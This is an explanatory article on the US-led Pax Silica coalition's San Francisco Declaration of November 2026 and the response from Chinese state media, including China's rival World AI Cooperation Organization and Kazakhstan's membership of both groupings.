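# Chinese state media's response to the Pax Silica San Francisco Declaration

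## The declaration of 15 November 2026 and the newspaper that answered it

On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, a pledge to protect the technology and infrastructure on which artificial intelligence depends. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals, chips and chipmaking machines to energy, data centres, software and transport. On 24 and 25 November, *Science and Technology Daily* (*Keji Ribao*), a Chinese state newspaper, answered with commentaries in Chinese and English.

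Science and Technology Daily's longer English piece, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), carries the byline "Staff Reporters". A day later, the newspaper published a short text with a video, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), signed by Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli. They accused the ten countries of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security. "Small circle" translates *xiao quanzi*, the standard Chinese official phrase for a group of countries that shuts others out.

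How much this reply matters depends on what the ten governments had agreed to and on the newspaper's standing among Chinese state media.

### Pax Silica and its members

Pax Silica is mock Latin for something like "silicon peace", and Chinese outlets translate it that way. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched and leads the coalition. *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, an article in the Indian weekly Open Magazine, lists the coalition's fields as critical minerals, energy, advanced manufacturing, semiconductors and AI infrastructure.

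That breadth confused people at first. Some in India took Pax Silica for a semiconductor group. Others called it a "club" whose insiders could use chokepoints in the chip supply to pressure everyone else, so the suspicion of a closed club was not confined to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, points out that the State Department had presented the project from the beginning as more about AI than chips.

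A government joins Pax Silica by signing its founding declaration of December 2025. The text, reprinted in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, is general in tone. Members commit to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security" and recall President Trump's call for lasting economic alliances that promote trusted technology. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic affairs, names Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Australia among the founding signatories, and complains that the criteria for joining are unclear.

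India joined Pax Silica in February 2026. The largest group followed in June, around the time of a summit in Washington: the European Union, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises a State Department list that also has ten newcomers.

Sources disagree on the number of signatories. Open Magazine gives 24, while Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 20 countries and the EU, but omits Taiwan, Chile, El Salvador and Panama. Adding Chile, El Salvador and Panama to that list makes 24 parties including the EU, so 24 is probably the right figure for formal members, though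 Taiwan's place in the coalition is a separate question.

The June summit also produced the AI Opportunity Statement, a joint statement on AI partnership that 35 countries signed. The coalition now has three documents with different signatories, so readers can easily confuse the support for one with the support for another.

| Document | Date | Who signed | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025, with later joiners | About 24 parties by the end of June 2026 | General principles on AI supply chains; signing it makes a government a member |
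| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 countries, some of them outside the coalition | Growth-friendly AI policy in preference to strict regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | Ten members | Protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure |

### What the ten governments signed

The signing took place at a "Founders Retreat" that Helberg convened in San Francisco. A State Department photograph in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) shows officials from all ten countries: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. These are the United States and the founders on CEPA's list, plus India and Qatar.

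The Indian news agency ANI quoted the declaration and the State Department's press release at length in a report that Times of Oman published as *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The signatories treat economic security as fundamental to national security. They use the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout, where most governments would say AI, and they set out two categories of assets to protect together.

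The term *sensitive technologies* covers goods, software, materials and knowledge, along with the components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities behind them. They count as sensitive if a hostile party that stole or otherwise acquired them would gain a significant military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or would pose a risk to national and economic security.

*Critical infrastructure* means the physical and digital systems that support the supply chain and essential services, including ports, terminals, transport networks, communications, logistics systems, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories worry about disruption, hostile control and outsiders seeing the data that flows through these systems.

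These definitions are very broad. They plainly cover chip designs and lithography machines, but they might also cover a container terminal or the software that schedules its cranes. This breadth is useful to governments that want freedom to act later, and it was one of the things European governments objected to.

The ten also agree that they should reduce excessive dependence through diversified and trusted suppliers. They recognise the importance of addressing economic coercion, which means one government using trade or supplies to put pressure on another, and "non-market policies and practices", diplomatic shorthand for subsidies and other state support that distort competition. The declaration includes a proposal for five working groups:

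- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of SI in key sectors of the economy
- cooperation on supply chains across the layers of SI technology
- "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs
- SI security and resilience

The State Department described the result as "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The baseline exists, but most of the path is still to come.

The most useful account of the declaration's legal force is a long report that Guancha, a Shanghai news site, published on 16 November and the portal Phoenix carried as 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Guancha's reporters wrote that the declaration mainly sets out principles and working arrangements. It contains no common list of controlled technologies and creates no legally binding joint system of export controls (government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods and technology abroad)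 on China. A brief report in English, Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), also found no immediate trade restrictions in it. The declaration therefore did not stop a Chinese firm from buying a component from Japan on 16 November that it could lawfully buy on 14 November.

The signatories do, however, call for stronger enforcement of *national* policies that protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure from "undue access, influence or control". Each government already has such policies, and several have export controls. If the declaration comes to restrict trade, it will most likely be because each country tightens its own rules in consultation with the others. This would not require a treaty, and outsiders might find it hard to tell which restrictions the declaration had influenced.

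Funding is also an open question. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) reports that a search of public records did not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. According to the article, the department also spoke of up to $50 million for the "Silicon Highway", a proposed AI-assisted cargo-checking system that would start in Panama, but the public grants listing shows estimated total funding of $0. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to verify that anyone had won the award.

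The Silicon Highway is separate from the declaration, but it suggests how a working mechanism could look. Customs officers would combine shipping records with cryptographic checks and AI risk assessments to clear qualifying cargo faster. Bureaucracy Times notes that this raises the question of what happens to companies that fail to win trusted-shipper status.

### China, unnamed

The declaration does not mention China by name, as Bureaucracy Times confirms, but few people doubt that the signatories had it in mind. CEPA makes the same observation about Pax Silica's language, which uses "countries of concern" instead of a name. The Financial Times, whose report Open Magazine and Guancha both relayed, presented the pact as a US effort to depend less on the parts of the supply chain that China controls, especially rare earths. The Indian agency PTI placed it "amid competition with China" in a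 report that Deccan Chronicle published as *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Before San Francisco, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), on the June summit, had already described the coalition's aim as reducing global dependence on China.

Most of the ten signatories trade heavily with China, and a declaration that names no adversary is easier for them to sign and to defend in Beijing. The omission also leaves Chinese officials and journalists to decide whether to treat the pact as aimed at China. Guancha's report, carried on 凤凰网, treated it that way in its first sentence.

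### Why ten signed and others did not

American officials mainly argue that dependence is dangerous. At the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Helberg said in January 2026 that "opponents" were turning AI supply chains into tools of political coercion and that dependency was "being used as a leash". He used a similar phrase when India joined the following month, and Lokmat Times used it in the headline *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. On this view, a government that relies on one foreign source for a vital material has lost some of its freedom even if the supplier never cuts it off.

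In November, Helberg gave the Financial Times a more practical reason. He said no government can protect the whole chain alone, because design expertise, chipmaking equipment and the ports that handle the finished chips may each be in a different country.

In its launch statement, which the Indian site LatestLY carried, the State Department also said that Pax Silica is "not about isolating others" and described it as coordination among partners who want to stay competitive. That is slightly at odds with Helberg's statement, elsewhere in his Hudson speech, that the United States must make American-led systems the global default. Protection against coercion and a larger market share are both legitimate aims for a government, but they are different, and a country that shares the worry about coercion need not want American-led systems to gain market share.

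The other signatories have their own reasons for signing. Erez Askal, who heads the National AI Directorate in the Israeli prime minister's office, spoke of "Collaborative Sovereignty", meaning that a country keeps its technological independence through deep alliances and cannot build it in isolation. According to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026), a central aim is to stop sensitive know-how from leaking, and the partners also want more varied sources of supply. Israel expects to contribute its experience in defence and cybersecurity and to gain influence over how the coalition develops. That is a reasonable bargain for a small country with a large technology sector, even if the United States writes most of the rules.

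If the count of 24 members is right, 14 did not sign on 15 November. They include every member from the European Union, the EU itself, Norway, the Philippines, Kazakhstan and all the Latin American members. Absence from a retreat for "founders" need not mean disagreement, and no public explanation is available for most of these members, though the European case is better documented.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had signed the founding declaration on 25 June. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), it promised more resilient supply chains and new opportunities for European business. The Commission regarded the document as a political statement without legal force, according to Euronews, which Tao (2026) cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese tabloid Global Times.

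EU countries found the November text harder to accept. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that they objected to vague definitions, the wording on superintelligence and risks to their freedom to regulate. Guancha's report on 凤凰网 adds that some member states wanted objective criteria for what counts as a sensitive technology or as critical infrastructure. They feared that without such criteria, the US government could invoke supply chain security to press its allies into new restrictions.

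They had in mind the AI chip export rules that the Biden administration drew up in 2025, which sorted countries into categories with different levels of access and placed some EU members in a restricted one. The Trump administration withdrew the rules before they took effect, but the episode had shown that an American policy could treat parts of the EU's single market differently.

The dispute over "Super Intelligence" was partly legal. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to the terms it defines, and a new term in an international text could make it unclear how that law applies. The Commission asked for a clarification, and the final text has a footnote explaining that for some participants "Super Intelligence" means artificial intelligence.

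On 11 November the member states authorised the Commission to negotiate for the EU. But they had not finished coordinating among themselves by 15 November, so the Commission had no authority to sign that day.

Helberg's side expected the delay to be short. The Financial Times reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission would probably sign within about a week. Their signatures would matter in practice because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and German firms are strong in precision manufacturing and industrial automation.

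English and Chinese reports up to early December do not confirm that the four have signed, but German or Dutch papers may have reported a signature that the international press did not cover. The declaration had ten signatories on the day, but that count may already be out of date.

### Science and Technology Daily and the ranking of official voices

Science and Technology Daily is a national newspaper under China's Ministry of Science and Technology. It has appeared since the 1980s and writes for researchers, engineers, managers in technology companies, and the officials who deal with them. Its English pages are for foreign readers and have sections called "Cooperation", "Innovation China" and "Experts in China". Both English commentaries on the declaration ran under "Insight".

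This makes it an official paper, but not one of the most senior. People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, ranks well above it, as do the state news agency Xinhua and the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. Global Times, which belongs to People's Daily, is much better known abroad and much more outspoken, but its fame doesn't reflect its authority. All of these are state media because the state or the Party owns or directs them. Readers in China distinguish between them, but foreign headlines of the "China says" type tend to treat them as interchangeable.

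The Foreign Ministry responded to the declaration on 16 November, when a spokesperson answered a reporter's question. The form of a statement matters as much as the outlet. A spokesperson speaks for the government, and other governments can quote the words back to Chinese diplomats, but an answer to a reporter is among the ministry's milder responses. When the ministry wants to raise the stakes, it issues a formal statement in its own name.

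An editorial (*shelun*) in People's Daily carries the authority of the Party leadership. The paper publishes editorials rarely, without a byline, and for major occasions. Articles it attributes to "our commentator" rank below editorials, and columns under collective pen names rank below those. The best known of these pen names on foreign affairs is Zhong Sheng, which means "the sound of the bell" and also sounds like "the voice of China" in Chinese. People who study Chinese signalling watch for complaints that move up these ranks, because a move from a column to an editorial usually means that the leadership has taken the matter up.

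A commentary by reporters at a ministry's newspaper ranks well below all this. The reporters have to keep to the official line, and their editors would be unlikely to print a piece that contradicted the Foreign Ministry. But senior officials don't have to read the commentary before it is published, and it doesn't commit the government to anything, so the reporters have more freedom than a diplomat. They can argue at length, cite foreign sources and use a word like "blockading". If the tone later becomes inconvenient, officials can stop mentioning the article without retracting anything.

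The two English pieces fit this description. Both carry reporters' bylines, and neither ran as an editorial. They are good evidence of which arguments the science ministry's newspaper considered safe and useful to put before foreign readers nine days after the signing. They are weak evidence of what the Chinese government intends to do about Pax Silica, and the ministry's brief answer of 16 November deserves more weight on that question.

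## 2023 to 2026: the AI cooperation China offers

China had been offering other governments its own version of AI cooperation for more than two years when the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Four texts make up most of the offer. The November commentaries name just the oldest, the Global AI Governance Initiative, although only the newest creates an organisation.

| Text | Date | Who stands behind it | Legal force | What it provides |
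|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | The Chinese government | None | Principles only |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building | July 2024 | The UN General Assembly, on China's proposal | A recommendation | No fund; China later added training courses |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | A conference in Shanghai | None | A list of areas for cooperation |
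| Agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | July 2026 | 38 founding members by November 2026 | A treaty, which members must ratify | A forum for work on standards, open-source AI and training |

### A statement of principles, October 2023

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The government still treats it as a basic text, and in November 2025 submitted it, in Chinese, as its contribution to a meeting of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (China, 2025). According to its preamble, countries should give development and security equal weight, reach consensus through dialogue, and build governance that is open, fair and effective.

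Many of the principles would look ordinary in a European or American document. They call on governments to test AI systems according to their risk, protect personal data, prevent discrimination and be careful with military uses. Others reflect Chinese concerns. Under these, a country that supplies AI to another should respect the recipient's sovereignty and obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate opinion abroad or interfere in another country's affairs. Every state, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI.

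In the passage most relevant to the dispute over Pax Silica, China opposes exclusive groups, formed along ideological lines, that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. "Unilateral coercive measures" is the usual Chinese term for sanctions and trade restrictions that one government imposes without UN approval.

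Xi spoke a day after the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips, so the passage was obviously aimed at those controls. It also fits Pax Silica, which began two years later. When journalists called the San Francisco Declaration a "small circle" in 2026, they were applying a complaint that had long been official policy.

No government joins or signs the Initiative, and China attached no money to it. China has not applied the supply-chain passage very strictly to itself. Since April 2025 it has required export licences for several rare earths that foreign electronics manufacturers need.

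### Training and the United Nations, 2024

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they lack. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, the United States supported it, and it passed without a vote. A few months earlier, China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. As late as mid-2024, then, the two governments could still back each other's resolutions, though neither resolution required much of them.

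The resolution covers only civilian AI. It recommends that governments help developing countries build AI capacity and keep the business environment for AI fair, open and non-discriminatory. A Chinese diplomat could cite that last phrase against export controls, though the American delegation evidently saw no conflict with US controls. Like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, it is not binding, and it created no fund.

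In September 2024, China's Foreign Ministry published an AI capacity-building plan and promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. That December, China and Zambia started a Group of Friends at the UN to promote AI capacity-building. This help was useful but modest, because training courses do not supply the chips or data centres that their graduates would need.

In September 2025, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a security and political grouping in which China and Russia are the largest powers, welcomed the UN resolution, the Chinese programme and the Group of Friends, and supported a core role for the UN, according to a summary of its statement by GMT8 Press (2025). This support was subject to members' own priorities and domestic laws, so each could decide how much to do.

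The English text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* opens by naming nine countries: Belarus, Iran, Kazakhstan, China, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. India, a full member of the SCO, is not among them. All nine later signed the WAICO agreement, while India joined Pax Silica. The omission suggests that part of the present division was already visible three months before Pax Silica began, though it does not reveal India's reasons.

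### An action plan and a proposal, July 2025

The Chinese government uses the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and forum in Shanghai, to present its AI diplomacy. The 2025 conference issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan, which included exporting American AI systems to allies.

The *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (full text in English, Xinhua, 2025) describes AI as a potential "international public good" that every country should be able to benefit from. Its 13 points include calls for governments to build computing centres and the clean power to run them, support open-source communities that work across borders, agree on technical standards through existing international bodies, and cooperate on safety testing. The plan also calls on countries that lead in AI to help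 the others with infrastructure, joint laboratories and training. It does not specify who would pay for any of this or by when.

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, he warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, about an emerging AI "monopoly". At that stage, China offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source AI models, which others may download and adapt. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) later gave the official reasons for WAICO as practising multilateralism and answering a call from the Global South (broadly, developing countries) to bridge the digital divide.

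China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization more than four months before Pax Silica launched, so the proposal cannot have been a reply to the coalition. Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea in November 2025. In June 2026, officials presenting a white paper on global governance said that preparations for the organization were under way (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

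### Shanghai, July 2026

Representatives of 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened and about three weeks after the Pax Silica summit in Washington. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China.

Xi opened the conference the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a major Chinese step to answer the Global South and unite the international community, and said it would be "an important milestone in the history of AI development". The Hong Kong magazine The Asset, in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, quoted him as saying that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not "a solo performance by a single country". The reported passages do not name the United States, just as the San Francisco Declaration did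 not name China four months later.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave the new body considerable respectability. He attended the signing, and at the opening he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", a long-standing UN position that suited his hosts.

The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference. It produced two further texts, an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The city describes both as outcome documents, which normally do not bind governments.

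The Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports that a Chinese official promised to provide powerful open-source models to the world. According to CGTN's *World AI Conference*, Fudan University announced a visiting-scholar programme for the Global South.

Open models are the most tangible thing China offers. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a long Global Times article, Chen and Gu (2026) cite the Chinese model Kimi K3 early in their case. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and they call it the world's largest open-source model by that measure. Anyone can download it, but running it takes a cluster of expensive AI chips, and the most advanced chips come from companies in Pax Silica countries or in Taiwan.

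### WAICO at the end of 2026

The Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the organisation's founding document. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises it in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describing WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. According to the summary, WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is meant to promote cooperation on AI and its governance, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

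RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) describes WAICO's functions more specifically. The notice comes from a regional communications body to which several former Soviet states belong. WAICO is to harmonise technical standards, make AI products from different suppliers work together, and support open-source development. It should also widen access to AI technologies and services.

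Neither summary describes a council, a secretariat or a voting rule. Neither gives the members' dues or the number of ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force. Those provisions will largely determine how much WAICO can do and how much China controls it.

Membership of the World AI Cooperation Organisation is open to all sovereign states, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) gives regional totals for the first 29 signatories and names some of them, and other reports name several more. *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), from the broadcaster CCTV (央视新闻), names eight countries that signed at the end of July.

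| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 and 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Pakistan, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar, among others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Ten countries | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

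The 37 signatories include no member of the European Union or of the G7 group of rich democracies, but they are not all Chinese allies. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies that want to keep their foreign policies independent. Seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, have also signed, including Vietnam, which has a long-running territorial dispute with China.

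China then became the first country to ratify. Signing a treaty normally shows that a government intends to be bound, and ratification is the later step by which it consents. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision with no reservations (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026). Lawmakers dealt with it in the same batch as laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

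Three days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said WAICO had 38 founding members. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a Xinhua report, quoted him as saying that China would work to get the organisation running and would focus it on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. He also invited more countries to join. He spoke of WAICO as still being set up, and its known work so far consists of collecting signatures and one ratification. When Chinese commentators compared it with Pax Silica in November, Pax Silica had held two summits and WAICO had not yet begun operating.

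### Doubts about the offer

China's texts oblige governments to do very little. Three of the four are not binding. The fourth, the WAICO agreement, is a treaty, but its published aims are to promote, support and harmonise, and nothing in the two summaries commits China to a sum of money, a number of chips or a particular model. Pax Silica's declarations are not binding either. WAICO is, on paper, the more formal arrangement because its members sign and ratify a treaty.

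Chinese commentators reply that China acts while others talk. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* ("What Counts in Global AI Governance Is Action", 2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), appeared on 15 November, the day the ten governments signed in San Francisco. It argues that governance is fragmented and lags behind technology, and that developing countries have far too little representation. As evidence of action, it notes that China ratified in less than four months.

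The point about representation is strong, but the point about speed is weaker because China's legislature does not normally delay treaties that the leadership wants. A published budget would be better evidence of China's commitment. A new organisation also may not solve fragmentation, since in August 2025 the UN General Assembly had already created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance, which every member state can join.

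Other doubts concern who controls WAICO. China proposed it, hosts it and was the first to ratify it. Outlook Business treats it as a bid to challenge American influence over AI rules. Chinese officials point to the body's independent status, the UN Charter and their principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". Guterres's presence helps their case, but the UN does not run WAICO. His warning about a handful of countries would also apply to WAICO if its voting rules turned out to favour the host.

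China also stands to gain from this cooperation. Officials trained in Shanghai, on Chinese models and to standards that Chinese engineers helped write, are more likely to buy Chinese cloud services and equipment later. In its own reports on the 2026 conference, the city celebrated business deals alongside the founding of WAICO. China does not really deny that it benefits, since "shared benefits" include its own, and Guo spoke of letting all countries share the dividends of AI. Technology diplomacy usually works this way, as Helberg's ambitions for American-led systems show.

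The offer might nevertheless reach further than these doubts suggest. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, an essay for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls Pax Silica and WAICO "rival architectures" but thinks a clean break between them is impossible. Governments can restrict the movement of chips and machines, but software crosses borders too easily. If she is right, China can deliver the open models it offers almost anywhere, including in Pax Silica countries, but would find it much harder to deliver computing power.

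### Why countries join, and the one that joined both

For a government with little AI industry, WAICO promises training, cheaper technology and a place in talks where others will write standards. A founding member can also expect some influence over rules not yet written. So far, joining appears to require little.

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence" and that every state should be able to build its own digital infrastructure. Assel Bitabar quotes him in *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an article for RUSI, a British defence think tank. As of 22 October 2026, she found, Kazakhstan was the only country to have joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, which by her count had 25 signatories after Italy joined in July.

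The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed both documents within about three weeks. Bitabar explains this by what the United States and China each offer. American companies provide the chips. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia processors, and the first was delayed by the wait for a US export licence. In June 2026 Kazakhstan also signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia, for a data centre site with a planned $10 billion investment and 100,000 processors. China supplies parts of several other layers of the AI stack, and membership of WAICO gives Kazakhstan a say in the rules.

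The licence delay illustrates the dependence that Chinese officials warn about, yet Kazakhstan responded by signing with both sides. Open models have not tied it to China either, since its two flagship Kazakh-language models are built on weights (the files that hold what a model has learned) published by the American company Meta.

Singapore, which signed the San Francisco Declaration, might become the second country in both groupings. Its digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that WAICO had invited Singapore to take part, that the government would consider the invitation, and that ASEAN had no common position on either grouping. The invitation supports China's claim that WAICO is open to countries in the American camp. Chinese reports that give the total of 38 founding members do not name the newest one, so more than one country may already belong to both groupings.

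Any government that wants to follow Kazakhstan has to consider Washington's reaction as well as Beijing's. In September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported that the United States had signaled that a country might not be able to stay in both.

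## December 2025 to August 2026: how state media built the case against Pax Silica

Most of what Chinese journalists wrote against the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 had already appeared in Chinese media by August. Officials said little at first. The language hardened as the coalition grew and became openly hostile in mid-August, when Reuters reported that the US State Department was preparing to make its partners choose between the American and Chinese groupings.

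### Two sentences in December

A day after Pax Silica was launched, a reporter from AFP, the French news agency, raised it at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's daily briefing. The reporter described an agreement on rare earths that the United States had signed with Japan, South Korea, Australia and others so that countries would not depend on China to develop AI. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on December 12, 2025* (2025), Guo replied only that he had noted the report and that parties should follow "the principles of market economy and fair competition" and together keep global supply chains stable.

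Guo did not criticise the United States by name, call the group a small circle or say that China opposed it. He was much blunter on other subjects that day. Moments earlier, asked about US action against oil tankers, he had said that China opposes "unilateral illicit sanctions", and he attacked the Japanese government in several long answers.

The founding declaration was general and did not name China, so it gave Guo little to denounce. Xi and Trump had also agreed a trade truce six weeks earlier, and Beijing may not have wanted to disturb it over a statement of principles. Rare earths were also an awkward subject, because other governments could have pointed to China's export licences and quoted Guo's line about fair competition back at him.

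### A "silicon curtain"

Seven governments joined over the following months: Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Finland, India, Sweden, the Philippines and Norway. *专家：中国要高度警惕美国主导的“硅和平”倡议* (2026), a report by the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik, lists them in that order, but CEPA counts the Emirates as a founder.

After India signed in February, Huanqiu, the Chinese-language Global Times, invited three scholars from state institutes to discuss the coalition. *环球圆桌对话：美国试图拉下一道冷战式“硅幕”？难！* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2026) features Li Zheng of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, Zhang Weiwei of the China Institute of International Studies and Liu Weidong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The editors' headline translates roughly as "The US is trying to lower a Cold War-style 'silicon curtain'? That will be hard!"

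Li's analysis is more careful than the headline. He described a plan for members to build a supply chain among themselves, from minerals and energy through chipmaking to data centres and logistics, and to depend less on any single source. They would also coordinate existing government tools, such as investment screening, export controls and technical standards.

Li wrote that each of these steps looked moderate but that together they widened the contest. In his view, the United States had been trying to control particular key technologies and was now applying the same security reasoning to mines, power supplies, industrial parks and cross-border links. He thought Washington had chosen first members that it trusted and whose industries complemented one another, so that the group would quickly reach a useful size. He considered China the obvious target, though the Americans had not named it.

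This reading has proved fairly accurate. The ten signatories in San Francisco extended protection to ports and energy networks, but they did not agree to joint export controls, which would have hurt China more.

The "silicon curtain" is a weaker idea than Li's analysis, because the Iron Curtain separated economies that traded little with each other, whereas most Pax Silica members trade heavily with China and intend to continue. The phrase still helped Chinese editors present a dispute about suppliers as one about dividing the world. In August, Chinese commentators returned to the image with the phrases "digital curtain" and "political iron curtain".

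### June: two commentaries from outside the state press

When the European Union joined around the time of the June summit, Global Times responded by publishing Tao's article, warning in the headline that the EU would give up its AI independence. Two other Chinese-language texts from that week are also relevant, although neither comes from Chinese state media.

In an interview with Sputnik, the Chinese commentator Zhou Chengyang called Pax Silica a tool for shutting China out, the standard complaint by then. He also thought it might work, which was unusual. If the members aligned their export controls, he said, China would find it harder to obtain advanced chips, and its countermeasures would be less effective.

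Zhou noted that the Philippines, Greece and Panama have important ports, that some members lie at key points of China's Belt and Road programme, and that Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan are rich in minerals, including lithium, copper and uranium. He told Sputnik that Chinese chips and models were maturing but still lagged considerably behind those of the United States. He advised Beijing to speed up domestic innovation, exploit disagreements inside the coalition and work with the Global South. He also wanted China to keep export controls on critical minerals as leverage, a tactic he described as not new but effective.

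If Zhou is right about minerals, Helberg has a point about dependence, because customers have a reason to look for another supplier when their current one can effectively threaten to withhold a material. Chinese state newspapers generally present Pax Silica as a threat invented in Washington, so they have to avoid repeating Zhou's argument.

The other text, Sing Tao Daily's *「矽谷和平」倡議 畫地為牢* (2026), appeared on 27 June in the Hong Kong newspaper's US edition. Its title ends with an idiom for fencing oneself in, literally drawing a circle on the ground and treating it as a prison. The page credits no other publication, and the "STDAILY" in the name of an image file apparently stands for Sing Tao Daily, though the website of the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily uses the same letters. The text therefore shows how widely the arguments circulated in June, but it is not evidence of what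 the science ministry's newspaper was printing.

The Sing Tao commentator argued that AI grew out of papers, code and open-source work that researchers share across borders, so an AI ecosystem without China would be like a periodic table without carbon. The commentator also argued that the supply chain has hundreds of links, from rare earths to finished applications, and that companies will pay more if they give up the cheapest and fastest-improving Chinese parts. Finally, the commentator said that people who shut others out hurt themselves, because a technological community without a strong rival grows arrogant and stagnates.

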